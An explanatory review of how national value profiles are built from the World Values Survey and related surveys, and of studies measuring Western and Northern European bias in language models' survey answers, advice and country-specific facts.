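# Western bias in language model outputs and the overlap of cultures in model-described national value profiles

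## How are the values of nations measured and mapped?

Western bias in a language model is a tendency to answer questions about values much as people in Northern Europe and the English-speaking countries would. A separate problem is that a model asked to describe particular nations can make them look more alike than surveys show. Identifying either problem requires comparing the model's answers with surveys of people, so the findings can be no more reliable than the surveys and the calculations used to turn them into a map.

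A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text which words tend to follow others, and uses this to reply to an instruction, called a prompt. To ask it a survey question, a researcher puts the question and its answer scale in the prompt and asks for a number. For example, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told each model "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", asked how happy it was on a scale from 1 to 4, and told it not to give reasons. The model's default answer is its reply to a prompt like this one, which names no country. A country prompt adds the respondent's country, for example by saying that they were born in Thailand and live there.

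In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) had four current models estimate what share of a population would choose each option, rather than give a single number. They repeated every query ten times and averaged the results. Tao and colleagues themselves caution that people and models may reach their answers in quite different ways, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) examines whether this kind of measurement is valid.

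### Two surveys and their merger

The World Values Survey began in 1981. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page, it is a network of national research teams that each find their own funding, and its questionnaire has about 250 questions. Most interviews are face to face. *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti, 2020) reports that the sixth wave (2010–2014) covered more than 85,000 people in 60 countries, with a representative sample of at least 1,000 adults in each country. The seventh wave ended in 2022.

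The European Values Study, from which the World Values Survey grew, is smaller, with five waves, one every nine years, in 49 countries. Researchers can merge the two datasets into the Integrated Values Surveys, which hold 666,907 interviews from 1981 to 2022. The merged file keeps questions asked at least twice in one programme or at least once in each. Published counts of the countries it covers differ. The European Values Study's *Integrated Values Surveys (IVS) 1981-2022* page lists 118 countries and territories, while the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024) gives 120 in its table and 115 in its text. The latest joint round alone covers 92.

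Survey coverage is thinnest on the most sensitive questions. In the sixth wave, more than 30 percent of answers were missing for the question on homosexuality in Yemen and the one on petitions in Algeria. Tao and colleagues had to drop Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan from their map because each had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions the map requires. Daryani and colleagues found the gaps concentrated in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. The survey data are therefore weakest for some of the countries furthest from the West, which is a problem for any study of Western bias.

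### Ten questions and two axes

A value map is a plot in which each country is a point and distance stands for difference in values. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the World Values Survey, and his colleague Christian Welzel built the best-known one from ten questions. *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the variables, explains that they used so few because five questions are enough to reproduce each axis. The correlations below come from that guide and describe 65 societies in the 1990s.

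| Question | Answer scale | Answer at the traditional or survival end | Correlation with the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional to secular-rational** | | | |
| Importance of God in one's life | 1–10 | Very important | 0.91 |
| Qualities children should learn (autonomy index) | Up to five from a list | Obedience and religious faith over independence and determination | 0.88 |
| Abortion | 1–10 | Never justifiable | 0.78 |
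| National pride | 1–4 | Very proud | 0.78 |
| Greater respect for authority | Good, don't mind, bad | Good | 0.72 |
| **Survival to self-expression** | | | |
| Most important national goals (post-materialism index) | 1–3 | Order and stable prices over a say in government and free speech | 0.86 |
| Happiness | 1–4 | Not very happy | 0.81 |
| Homosexuality | 1–10 | Never justifiable | 0.78 |
| Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do | Would never do | 0.77 |
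| Trust in other people | Most can be trusted, or can't be too careful | Can't be too careful | 0.56 |

Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, tie each axis to a stage of economic history. They argue that the shift from farming to industry weakens religion, deference and national pride, and so moves a country from traditional towards secular-rational values. The later shift to a service and knowledge economy, in which people grow up taking survival for granted, they say moves it from survival towards self-expression values: tolerance, trust, participation and concern for quality of life.

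Countries' relative positions on both axes change little over time. Scores from one survey wave to the next correlate at 0.92 on the traditional axis and 0.95 on the survival axis, which makes them about as stable as national income.

### From answers to a point: Sweden

The simplest method starts by averaging each country's answers to a fixed set of questions. These averages form its national value profile. De Benedictis and colleagues used this method for 54 countries in the sixth wave. On the ten-point scales, Swedes averaged 8.47 for the justifiability of homosexuality and 8.00 for abortion, against overall means of 3.35 and 3.24. On the post-materialism index, they averaged 2.24, against 1.73 overall. These three averages and seven others make up Sweden's profile, which is used to place it on the map.

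These numbers are on different scales, so the next step is to standardise them by subtracting each question's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Sweden is 5.1 points above the mean on homosexuality and only half a point above it on post-materialism, but national averages on post-materialism range only from 1.28 in Tunisia to 2.24 in Sweden. As a share of the range between the lowest and highest country, Sweden's lead over the mean is about 70 percent on homosexuality and 53 percent on post-materialism, which is a fairer comparison. Standardising makes the same kind of adjustment, using the standard deviation instead of the range. Sweden had the highest average of all 54 countries on these three questions, so it also has the highest standardised scores on them.

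Principal component analysis reduces each country's ten standardised scores to two coordinates. The first is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between countries. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Sweden is at the far lower right of the plot by De Benedictis and colleagues.

On the published map it sits at the upper right instead, because Inglehart and Welzel use varimax rotation and De Benedictis and colleagues do not. This step turns the axes until each question counts heavily toward one axis and little toward the other. Without it, most of the questions about religion, morality and trust fell on De Benedictis and colleagues' horizontal axis, and happiness and post-materialism dominated the vertical one. What "up" and "right" mean on a value map therefore depends on choices like this. Rotating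 the axes doesn't change the distances between countries, but stretching one axis more than the other does.

There are two other recipes in use. The World Values Survey's own procedure, which Tao and colleagues replicated, runs the component analysis on individual respondents, rescales each person's two scores and only then averages by country:

- horizontal position = 1.81 × first component + 0.38
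- vertical position = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* applies the same constants to country averages, so a distance of 1 there may not equal a distance of 1 in Tao and colleagues' work.

Daryani and colleagues average the standardised scores on each axis instead of using component analysis. A country's score on homosexuality therefore makes up a fifth of its position between survival and self-expression. Its score on abortion makes up only an eighth of its position on the traditional axis, because the question on children's qualities is counted as four separate items, which make up half of that axis. This method is more transparent, since the same calculation applies to survey respondents and to models.

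Researchers place a model on the map by standardising its answers with the survey's means and standard deviations and applying the survey's weights. This takes no new analysis because people's answers have already fixed the map.

### Cultural zones

Inglehart and Welzel also divided the map into cultural zones, groups of countries with a shared religious or colonial past. In 2010 they listed Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, the English-speaking countries, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Orthodox and Confucian-influenced societies. The World Values Survey's *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map* (2020) has a single African-Islamic zone. The idea behind the zones appears earlier in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), in which Inglehart and Baker studied 65 societies and argued that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or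 communist heritage has an effect on values that persists despite economic development.

In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) compared the cultural zones with two economic measures, income per head and the share of workers in industry, to see how much each explained about national values.

| Share of differences between countries explained | Traditional to secular-rational | Survival to self-expression |
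|---|---|---|
| Economic facts alone | 33% | 76% |
| Cultural zones alone | 56% | 53% |
| Both together | 76% | 79% |

On the survival axis, the zones add only three points to what the economy already explains. Someone who knew only a country's income and workforce could therefore place it fairly well between survival and self-expression, but would do much worse on the traditional axis. The same is true of a language model, so a good score on the survival axis is weak evidence that it knows a culture.

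The zones are also less tidy in the data than on the printed map. The Institute for Futures Studies warns that the published maps are hand-drawn and approximate. When De Benedictis and colleagues plotted the individual countries, the groups clustered but overlapped somewhat, and their members were scattered across different quadrants. When a model's output blurs two zones, it may in some cases reflect overlap in the survey data.

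### What two dimensions leave out

Inglehart and Welzel report that the two axes explain more than 70 percent of cross-national variance, and De Benedictis and colleagues got 71 percent. That figure covers only differences between national averages on ten questions, which Inglehart and Welzel picked because they represent the two axes well. Among individual respondents, Tao and colleagues found that the same two components explain 39 percent of the variation. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* started from 64 questions common to the two surveys and found nine underlying factors. Its first two components explained 37 percent of the variation.

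Averages also don't show how values combine within a country. De Benedictis and colleagues imagine two countries. In each, half the people believe in God and half trust others, but the believers are the trusting half in one country and the distrustful half in the other. A map of averages puts both countries in the same spot. When the researchers measured this kind of difference across real countries, it had almost no correlation (−0.03) with distance on the usual map.

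Inglehart and Welzel concede that averages give only partial information. They argue that values differ far more between nations than within them, and that highly educated Americans, for example, are closer in basic values to less educated Americans than to educated Europeans. That seems a fair defence of using averages to compare whole countries, but it would not justify inferring an individual Swede's opinions from Sweden's position on the map.

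The map's vocabulary is not neutral either. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) announcement describes movement towards the upper right, where Sweden, Denmark and Norway are, as an "emancipatory moral progression". Researchers can use the map's coordinates without accepting that the upper right is better.

### Hofstede and Schwartz

Two other schemes are common in research on models. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede derived one from a survey of IBM employees. It had four dimensions at first: power distance (acceptance of hierarchy), individualism, masculinity (achievement over cooperation) and uncertainty avoidance. He and his collaborators later added long-term orientation and indulgence. *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility* recounts critics' objection that a survey of one company's staff cannot represent whole nations. In *Probing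 Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) point out that Hofstede's scheme gives each country only six aggregate scores, whereas the World Values Survey publishes results for each question.

Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, started with a theory of what all people need. He arranged ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, in a circle where adjacent values are compatible and opposite values conflict. To compare countries, he used a related set of seven orientations, including hierarchy and its opposite, egalitarianism.

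### Three faults a model can have

With a map in hand, it is possible to separate three faults that discussions of "cultural bias" often run together.

Defaulting to Western answers when the prompt names no country is a fault in the model. In Tao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Researchers often call this default WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Most subjects in psychological research come from such societies.

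Displacement is the distance and direction between a country's position in the survey and the position a model gives it when the prompt names that country. GPT-4o's answers for Jordan were within 0.36 units of Jordan's survey position, but its answers for Finland were 2.43 units from Finland's. A model whose default answers resemble those of Finns can therefore still misdescribe Finns when asked about them.

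Overlap depends on the gaps between countries, so one country's position is not enough to detect it. Suppose a model moves Egypt and Morocco up and to the right, and Norway and Denmark down and to the left, until Egypt lies as close to Norway as to Morocco. The African-Islamic zone and Protestant Europe are then no longer distinct on the map. A model that moved every country by the same amount in the same direction would misplace them all but cause no overlap, because the gaps between them would stay the same. Compression, in which the differences between countries come out smaller than in the survey, need not cause overlap either, since a map shrunk evenly to half its size still has distinct zones. Zones overlap when the gaps between them shrink much more than the gaps within them, and researchers have several formulas for comparing the two.

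## Whose values does a model express when no country is named?

Since at least 2023, researchers have asked models survey questions about values without naming a country. Across surveys and scoring methods, the models' answers have been closest to those of people in Northern Europe and the English-speaking countries. The studies agree less on which of these countries is closest, and a model's answers can differ noticeably even from those of its closest country.

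### The first tests

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT to questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They asked the model each question 1,000 times to approximate a national sample, and kept 262 variables after cleaning the data. A cluster analysis, which groups the populations with the most similar answers, put GPT next to the United States and Uruguay. Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands came next. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

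The researchers then tested whether the resemblance fades with cultural distance. They measured how well GPT matched each nation by correlating GPT's answers with the national averages across all the variables. For 49 of the nations, they compared this measure with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States. The correlation was −0.70, so GPT matched nations less well the more they differed from the United States. The match was closer for countries with higher scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index, higher income per head (correlations of 0.85 for both) and more internet use (0.69). Rich, connected countries also tend to be culturally close to the United States, so these figures can't show whether wealth or culture matters more.

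Two further tasks tested GPT on more than opinions. In the first, GPT had to choose the two most closely related of three words, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to one category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the second task, GPT listed ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It favoured personal traits over family ties and social roles, as WEIRD respondents do when they describe themselves. This misdescribes the average person, because most people don't live in WEIRD societies.

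The same year, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, tested a model made by their own company, Anthropic. They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,203 came from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Instead of taking one answer per question, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option and compared these probabilities with the shares of people in each country who chose it:

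- similarity of a model to a country = the average, over all questions, of 1 − the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions

The Jensen–Shannon distance is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. By this measure, the model was most similar to the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

Comparing whole distributions also shows that the model's answers were far less divided than Americans' answers, even though the United States ranked among its closest matches. Averages can hide this difference. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, but 41.2 percent of Americans chose it, as did 48.7 percent of Turks and 83.1 percent of Russians. On whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable"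 a probability of 0.8 percent, while about 31 percent of Americans chose that answer.

### Five versions of GPT on the value map

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024), on the Inglehart–Welzel map by asking them the map's ten questions. To reduce the influence of any one phrase, they used ten versions of the prompt, replacing "average human being" with terms such as "typical person" or "world citizen", and averaged the positions. They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI discontinued it before they could try the others. They then measured the distance from each model to each of 107 countries and territories.

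| Model | Two nearest | Two farthest | Average distance to all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14), Libya (5.04) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97) | Jordan (4.19), Moldova (4.17) | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34), Libya (4.22) | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) | 2.42 |

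GPT-3's average distance was 2.39, so four years of development had brought the default no closer to the world as a whole.

All five models leaned towards self-expression values. Their positions on the traditional to secular-rational axis varied from version to version, with no trend over time. The bias was therefore consistent only towards self-expression values, and a country's economy largely predicts how strongly its people hold those values. This makes it hard to tell whether the models lean towards Western countries or rich ones.

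The interpretation of this result depends on the wording of the prompt. If their prompt is taken literally, Tao and colleagues asked for the answers of an average human being, and answers typical of Finland are a poor estimate of those. Other researchers have asked a model for its own view, for which the correct answer is less obvious. Both requests have produced Western answers, but they measure different things.

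### Models released in 2026

Those tests used older models. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) is the broadest test of newer ones, covering ten models from four companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. It used the European Social Survey instead of the World Values Survey, partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and results in training. The data came from interviews with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024.

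Each model was asked 47 questions in English, 20 times each, with no country named and no role to play. Its most frequent answer to each question was compared with every respondent's. The score for one question is 1 minus the result of dividing the gap between the two answers by the number of options. If a person answers 8 on a ten-point question and the model answers 5, the score is 0.7. Averaging these scores over the questions that all the models answered gives an alignment score between 0 and 1 for each pair of person and model.

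Relative to each model's average, Swedes had the best match and Bulgarians the worst. The gap between them was 0.09, or about nine-tenths of a point on a ten-point question. Scandinavian and central European countries generally matched well, and some Balkan and Baltic countries matched poorly. The pattern was similar across models from all four developers, including DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and Mistral, which is European, so it isn't peculiar to American companies.

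Besides favouring some countries, models also matched people better when those people had more education, more money or less religious belief. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Some of this may reflect the same Western bias, because education and Western values go together worldwide. A study by Cindel White, Michael Muthukrishna and their colleagues, which the London School of Economics announced in March (LSE, 2026), analysed nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries and found that the more educated held values closer to those common in the United States, Britain and Western Europe.

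To test whether Bulgaria's low score simply reflects a different mix of people, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. The differences between countries hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country scores fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241. A Bulgarian and a Swede with similar backgrounds would therefore still tend to get different scores.

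The choice of questions mattered more. When the researchers used only 21 questions based on Schwartz's basic values, country explained a much smaller share of the variation in individual scores for most models. Each of these questions describes a fictional person and asks how similar the respondent is to them. The full set also covers practical matters such as gender equality and same-sex couples. Much of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria may therefore come from current political disputes rather than from abstract values like security or achievement.

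A high alignment score also doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.745, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Wightman and colleagues found that differences in how extreme people's answers were did not explain their main results, though these differences may explain part of the pattern in Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large.

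A survey of Europe can't show how models compare with people in Africa or most of Asia, but studies with wider coverage point the same way. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral and civic judgements with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and found the best match in WEIRD countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* gives ten models a position on the map, and all ten, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four older Chinese models, are in its self-expression half. Daryani and colleagues asked four 2026 models about "a population of adults". The answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from countries' surveyed positions, whereas the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of their map.

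### Nearer to Germany than to the United States

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single model's default values. It covers Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written set of principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Some of the principles draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Pourdavood investigated whether a model trained this way would still reflect one particular culture.

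Pourdavood took 55 of the World Values Survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA, prioritizing those on which countries disagree most. The questions covered what is morally justifiable, gender and family, religion, tolerance, political authority and the economy. The prompt told Claude to select the option "that best represents your view", and each question was asked five times. Claude refused in about 15 percent of cases, often on religion. Three questions produced no usable answer, so the comparison with national averages uses the other 52.

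Correlations with 89 countries ranged from 0.861 for Germany to 0.284 for Libya. The next highest after Germany were the Netherlands (0.846), New Zealand (0.844), Great Britain (0.816), Northern Ireland (0.801) and Sweden (0.800). The United States was 14th, at 0.769. A second method, which compared full distributions of answers, ranked the countries in almost the same order.

The exact ranks are uncertain because they rest on only 52 questions. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.77 to 0.92 for Germany and from 0.63 to 0.86 for the United States, so the two overlap considerably. But other evidence also places Northern Europe ahead of the United States. Tao and colleagues list the three countries nearest to each of four GPT models, and the United States is on none of the lists. When Pourdavood placed Claude on the two Inglehart–Welzel axes, its five nearest neighbours were Denmark,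 the Netherlands, Norway, Iceland and Germany, all in Protestant Europe.

The data allow a more precise description than "Western". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that Australia and the Nordic countries cluster towards the self-expression end of the map, while the United States remains closer to the survival end. A model with strong self-expression values will therefore tend to resemble Danes more than Americans. The label also groups countries that models match to very different degrees, such as Sweden and Bulgaria in Europe. It leaves out Uruguay, which Atari and colleagues found to be as close to GPT as the United States is. "WEIRD" has a similar problem, since Japan is educated, industrialised, rich and democratic but not Western.

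The United States came first in 2023 and 14th for Claude, but the two studies used different questions as well as different models. Atari and colleagues kept 262 variables from across the survey, while Pourdavood chose questions that divide nations, many of them about religion, sexuality and gender. Americans are more religious than most Northern Europeans, so this choice alone may have pushed the United States down the list. No study has yet asked both models the same questions, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference reflects a real change.

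### Answers outside every national average

Claude's answers could correlate strongly with Germany's even if they were higher on nearly every question. Correlation measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together from question to question, and a constant gap between them doesn't affect it.

Pourdavood had enough repeated answers to estimate a confidence interval for 47 questions. On 31 of them (66 percent), the whole interval lay outside the range of averages in 90 countries.

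| Question | Scale | Claude Sonnet 4 | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 1–10 | 10 | 1.12–9.02 |
| The death penalty is justifiable | 1–10 | 1 | 1.67–7.18 |
| Men make better leaders (4 = strongest disagreement) | 1–4 | 4 | 1.73–3.69 |
| Drug addicts as neighbours (2 = no objection) | 1–2 | 2 | 1.01–1.64 |
| The army taking over | 1–11 | 1 | 2.87–8.58 |
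| Income equality | 1–10 | 2 | 4.37–9.37 |

Atari and colleagues had found a milder form of this in 2023. GPT was most similar to WEIRD countries, but it was an outlier from all 65 nations on two of the less important components of their data.

The 66 percent figure should be read with caution because it compares one respondent with averages of thousands. On a question with only two options, a model that always gives the same answer will fall outside the range of national averages unless some country is unanimous. Falling outside that range can therefore mean little. On the question about drug addicts, the highest national average was 1.64, which implies that 64 percent of people in that country had no objection. Claude's answer counts as more extreme than any country's, even though nearly two-thirds of the people there gave the same answer.

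Pourdavood acknowledges a related problem with longer scales. An answer of 10 on homosexuality is the highest the scale allows, and it is less than one point above the highest national average. This explains the last two rows less well. On income equality, Claude did not choose the end of the scale, and its answer was still more than two points from the nearest national average. On the army taking over, the gap was almost two points.

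Some people may answer as Claude does, even though no country's population does as a whole. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts World Values Survey respondents into five types according to Schwartz's ten values and describes nations as different mixtures of these types. An answer that looks extreme compared with a country's average can be ordinary for one of the types within it.

Claude differs from a population in its consistency. It gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions, even though Pourdavood used the most random sampling setting available. No country's people agree nearly as much on these questions, which were chosen because people differ over them. Durmus and colleagues found the same lack of variation when an earlier Anthropic model was asked to choose between democracy and a strong economy.

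The results also held up in two checks. When Pourdavood removed the instruction to select a view and sent only the question, Claude refused 44 percent of the time, but on the 33 questions it answered under both conditions, its answers correlated at 0.98. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave answers that correlated with Sonnet's at 0.956 and differed by an average of 0.41 points. Neither check shows that the constitution is responsible, because both models also share much of the rest of Anthropic's training.

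Sonnet 4's extreme answers are a weak guide to how later Claude models answer. Wightman and colleagues found that the newer Opus 4.7 was one of two models that favoured the middle of the scale. They used a different survey and did not tell the models to choose a view, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

### Advice to users in twelve countries

Because few people ask a chatbot to rate abortion from 1 to 10, Pourdavood rewrote all 55 questions as requests for advice. The question on homosexuality, for example, became a message from a parent in a traditional family whose 19-year-old son has just come out as gay. The question on army rule became one from someone whose friends support a popular general against a corrupt government.

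Claude received each request once with no country named and once for each of 12 countries. The country versions opened with "I'm writing to you from", followed by Sweden, Germany, the United States, Australia, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, India, Bangladesh, Nigeria or Egypt. This produced 715 replies. A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4 then read each reply and estimated where its advice would fall on the original survey scale.

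Naming the country made almost no difference to the replies. Pourdavood measured the change as Cohen's *d*, the average shift divided by a standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 a small effect. Here *d* ranged from −0.174 for Bangladesh to +0.089 for France, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In the 11 countries with survey data to compare, only a quarter of the replies changed position. Of those, 60 percent moved towards the country's surveyed values and 40 percent moved away.

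By the study's own counts, the tone of the replies changed little between countries, although Pourdavood summarises the results as a change of tone without a change of substance. The same instance of Claude that scored the replies also sorted them by style. Of all 715 replies, 61 percent presented several perspectives while leaning towards one, 30 percent gave a clear recommendation, 5 percent gave competing views equal weight, and 3.5 percent deferred to the user's own culture or values. This mix was much the same for Egypt and Nigeria as for Sweden and Germany. It varied far more by subject. On gender and family, 80 percent of replies gave a clear recommendation and none deferred to the user, while on what is morally justifiable, only 13 percent gave a clear recommendation.

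Using Claude to score Claude is an obvious weakness. A human coder independently rated 40 of the replies and agreed closely with the model's scores, which makes gross errors unlikely. But Pourdavood notes that the coder shared the model's Western perspective, so both sets of scores might miss a change that an Egyptian reader would find important. The prompt also only mentioned the user's location while asking for advice. That is a different request from a country prompt, which did change GPT-4o's answers in Tao and colleagues' test.

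Whether such steadiness is a fault depends on the request. Knowing that a user is in Egypt does not establish what they believe, and they may be asking because they disagree with the people around them. Pourdavood's comparison of family obligations in Bangladesh and Sweden is a harder case, because the law, the social norms and the likely consequences of following the advice differ between the two countries. Advice that ignores these differences could harm a user in Bangladesh even if they share all of the model's values.

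## Does the bias appear in advice, writing and other everyday answers?

Models lean Western in ordinary use too, though less uniformly than in surveys. Their advice tends to favour individual choice, and they often add American facts to answers in other languages. But when told to pick a country as an example, they pick Japan more often than the United States. Nearly all of this evidence is about what models write, and much less is known about how their answers affect readers.

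### Advice on family, marriage and work

For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten dilemmas that set a person's own wishes against family, community or authority. Each ends with "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In another, the eldest child of ageing parents has a job offer abroad.

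Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the dilemmas for users from ten countries. For nine of the countries, each dilemma came in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version was in English, with no country named. This produced 840 replies in nine languages, although the number given in the paper's abstract is seven.

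Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then judged each reply. They scored it from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting duties to family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and compared them with a benchmark on the same scale, taken from a World Values Survey question chosen to fit the dilemma:

- gap = average score of the advice − the country's survey benchmark

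On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmarks. The gap was similar for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) and smaller for Gemini (+0.46). The country figures below are averages calculated from the study's published scores and benchmarks.

| Country | Advice | Survey benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.2 |
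| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.4 |

Jeripity Venkata reports the largest gaps for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82), but by these figures Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. Japan's gap is negative (−0.43), which the paper attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. But the advice for Japan and Nigeria was almost equally individualist, so their gaps differ mainly because their benchmarks differ.

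Those benchmarks are doubtful. Several are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which the paper explains as national averages at the ends of the survey's answer scale. That would require every respondent in Mexico, for example, to have given the same extreme answer. More likely, 1 and 5 stand for the lowest and highest countries in the survey. A 5 would then mean "the most individualist country" in the benchmark but "strongly individualist" in the advice, so subtracting one from the other would have no clear meaning. This would also help explain Japan's result, because Japan's benchmark is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, and no advice on those could have scored as more individualist.

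The paper may also have used the wrong survey questions. It uses item Q45 for attitudes to divorce and Q71 for deference to authority, but in the seventh-wave questionnaire, Q45 appears to be about respect for authority and Q71 about confidence in the government.

The scores for the advice itself don't depend on the benchmarks. They average above 3 for every country, but they vary with the country named. For the same dilemmas in English, the average was 3.05 when the user was from India and 4.40 when the user was from Germany. In Pourdavood's test, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4's advice barely changed with the user's country.

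The judges knew the user's country, which could have influenced their scores. An accidental check suggests this made little difference. English is the study language for Nigeria, so the Nigerian version that named no country had the same text as the American one. The judges gave the replies 4.17 and 4.23. Because the text was the same, a third of the Nigerian replies answered a prompt with no sign that the user was Nigerian, and their distance from Nigerian values is weak evidence of how models treat Nigerians.

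The wording of the dilemmas probably raised the scores too. In most of them, the user has already said what they want. One says "I do not want to give up my career", and another, whose doctor has recommended therapy, says "I feel I genuinely need help". Supporting the user's wishes counts as individualist, even though advisers in many cultures might do the same. The widest gaps were on women's careers (+1.85) and arranged marriage (about +1.8). When the user wanted to challenge a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the benchmark (−0.26).

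No users took part in this study, so it can't show whether anyone followed the advice or was worse off for it.

A model can also favour one outlook by leaving others out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 27 models mentioned religion when answering everyday ethical questions, such as how to forgive someone or save a marriage after infidelity. An answer got full marks if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. The models mentioned religion less than people expected, especially on practical troubles such as grief, addiction and family conflict. They mentioned it more often on abstract subjects such as death and the meaning of life.

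The size of this shortfall is uncertain. The researchers surveyed 1,125 Americans about 343 questions, then kept the 150 on which the models fell furthest short of people's expectations, so a shortfall on those 150 was almost guaranteed. Because the survey covered Americans, it shows that models are more secular than people in one Western country expect. This fits the finding that the models' survey answers are closer to Northern Europe's than to America's. The study did not test whether an answer that leaves out prayer serves a grieving person worse.

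### Facts and examples

Early chatbots sometimes gave American answers in other languages. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes ChatGPT listing Thanksgiving and other holidays of English-speaking countries when asked in other languages about holidays. The models it tested are now obsolete. Wingate and colleagues also cite research on Arab cultural contexts by Naous and colleagues (2024) as evidence that models default to Western norms.

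More recent models still do this with everyday facts. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" They asked the questions in 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 places. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only clue to the country.

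In the 11 languages other than English, 50 percent of replies included the American answer. If the models had drawn evenly on the places where each language is spoken, 26 percent would have included it, because some of those places share an answer with the United States. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

Most of these American answers appeared alongside the correct local one, in 17.5 percent of replies. Asked in Korean for the international phone code, for example, one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7 percent, the model gave an answer that matched the American one but was also valid in some places where the language is spoken. In 6.5 percent, the American answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, for example, a model gave the date of the US Constitution.

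The last two kinds are the most likely to cause harm. If a Spanish speaker asks for the emergency number and is told 911, the answer is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain. The researchers did not look for cases where this had happened to a real user.

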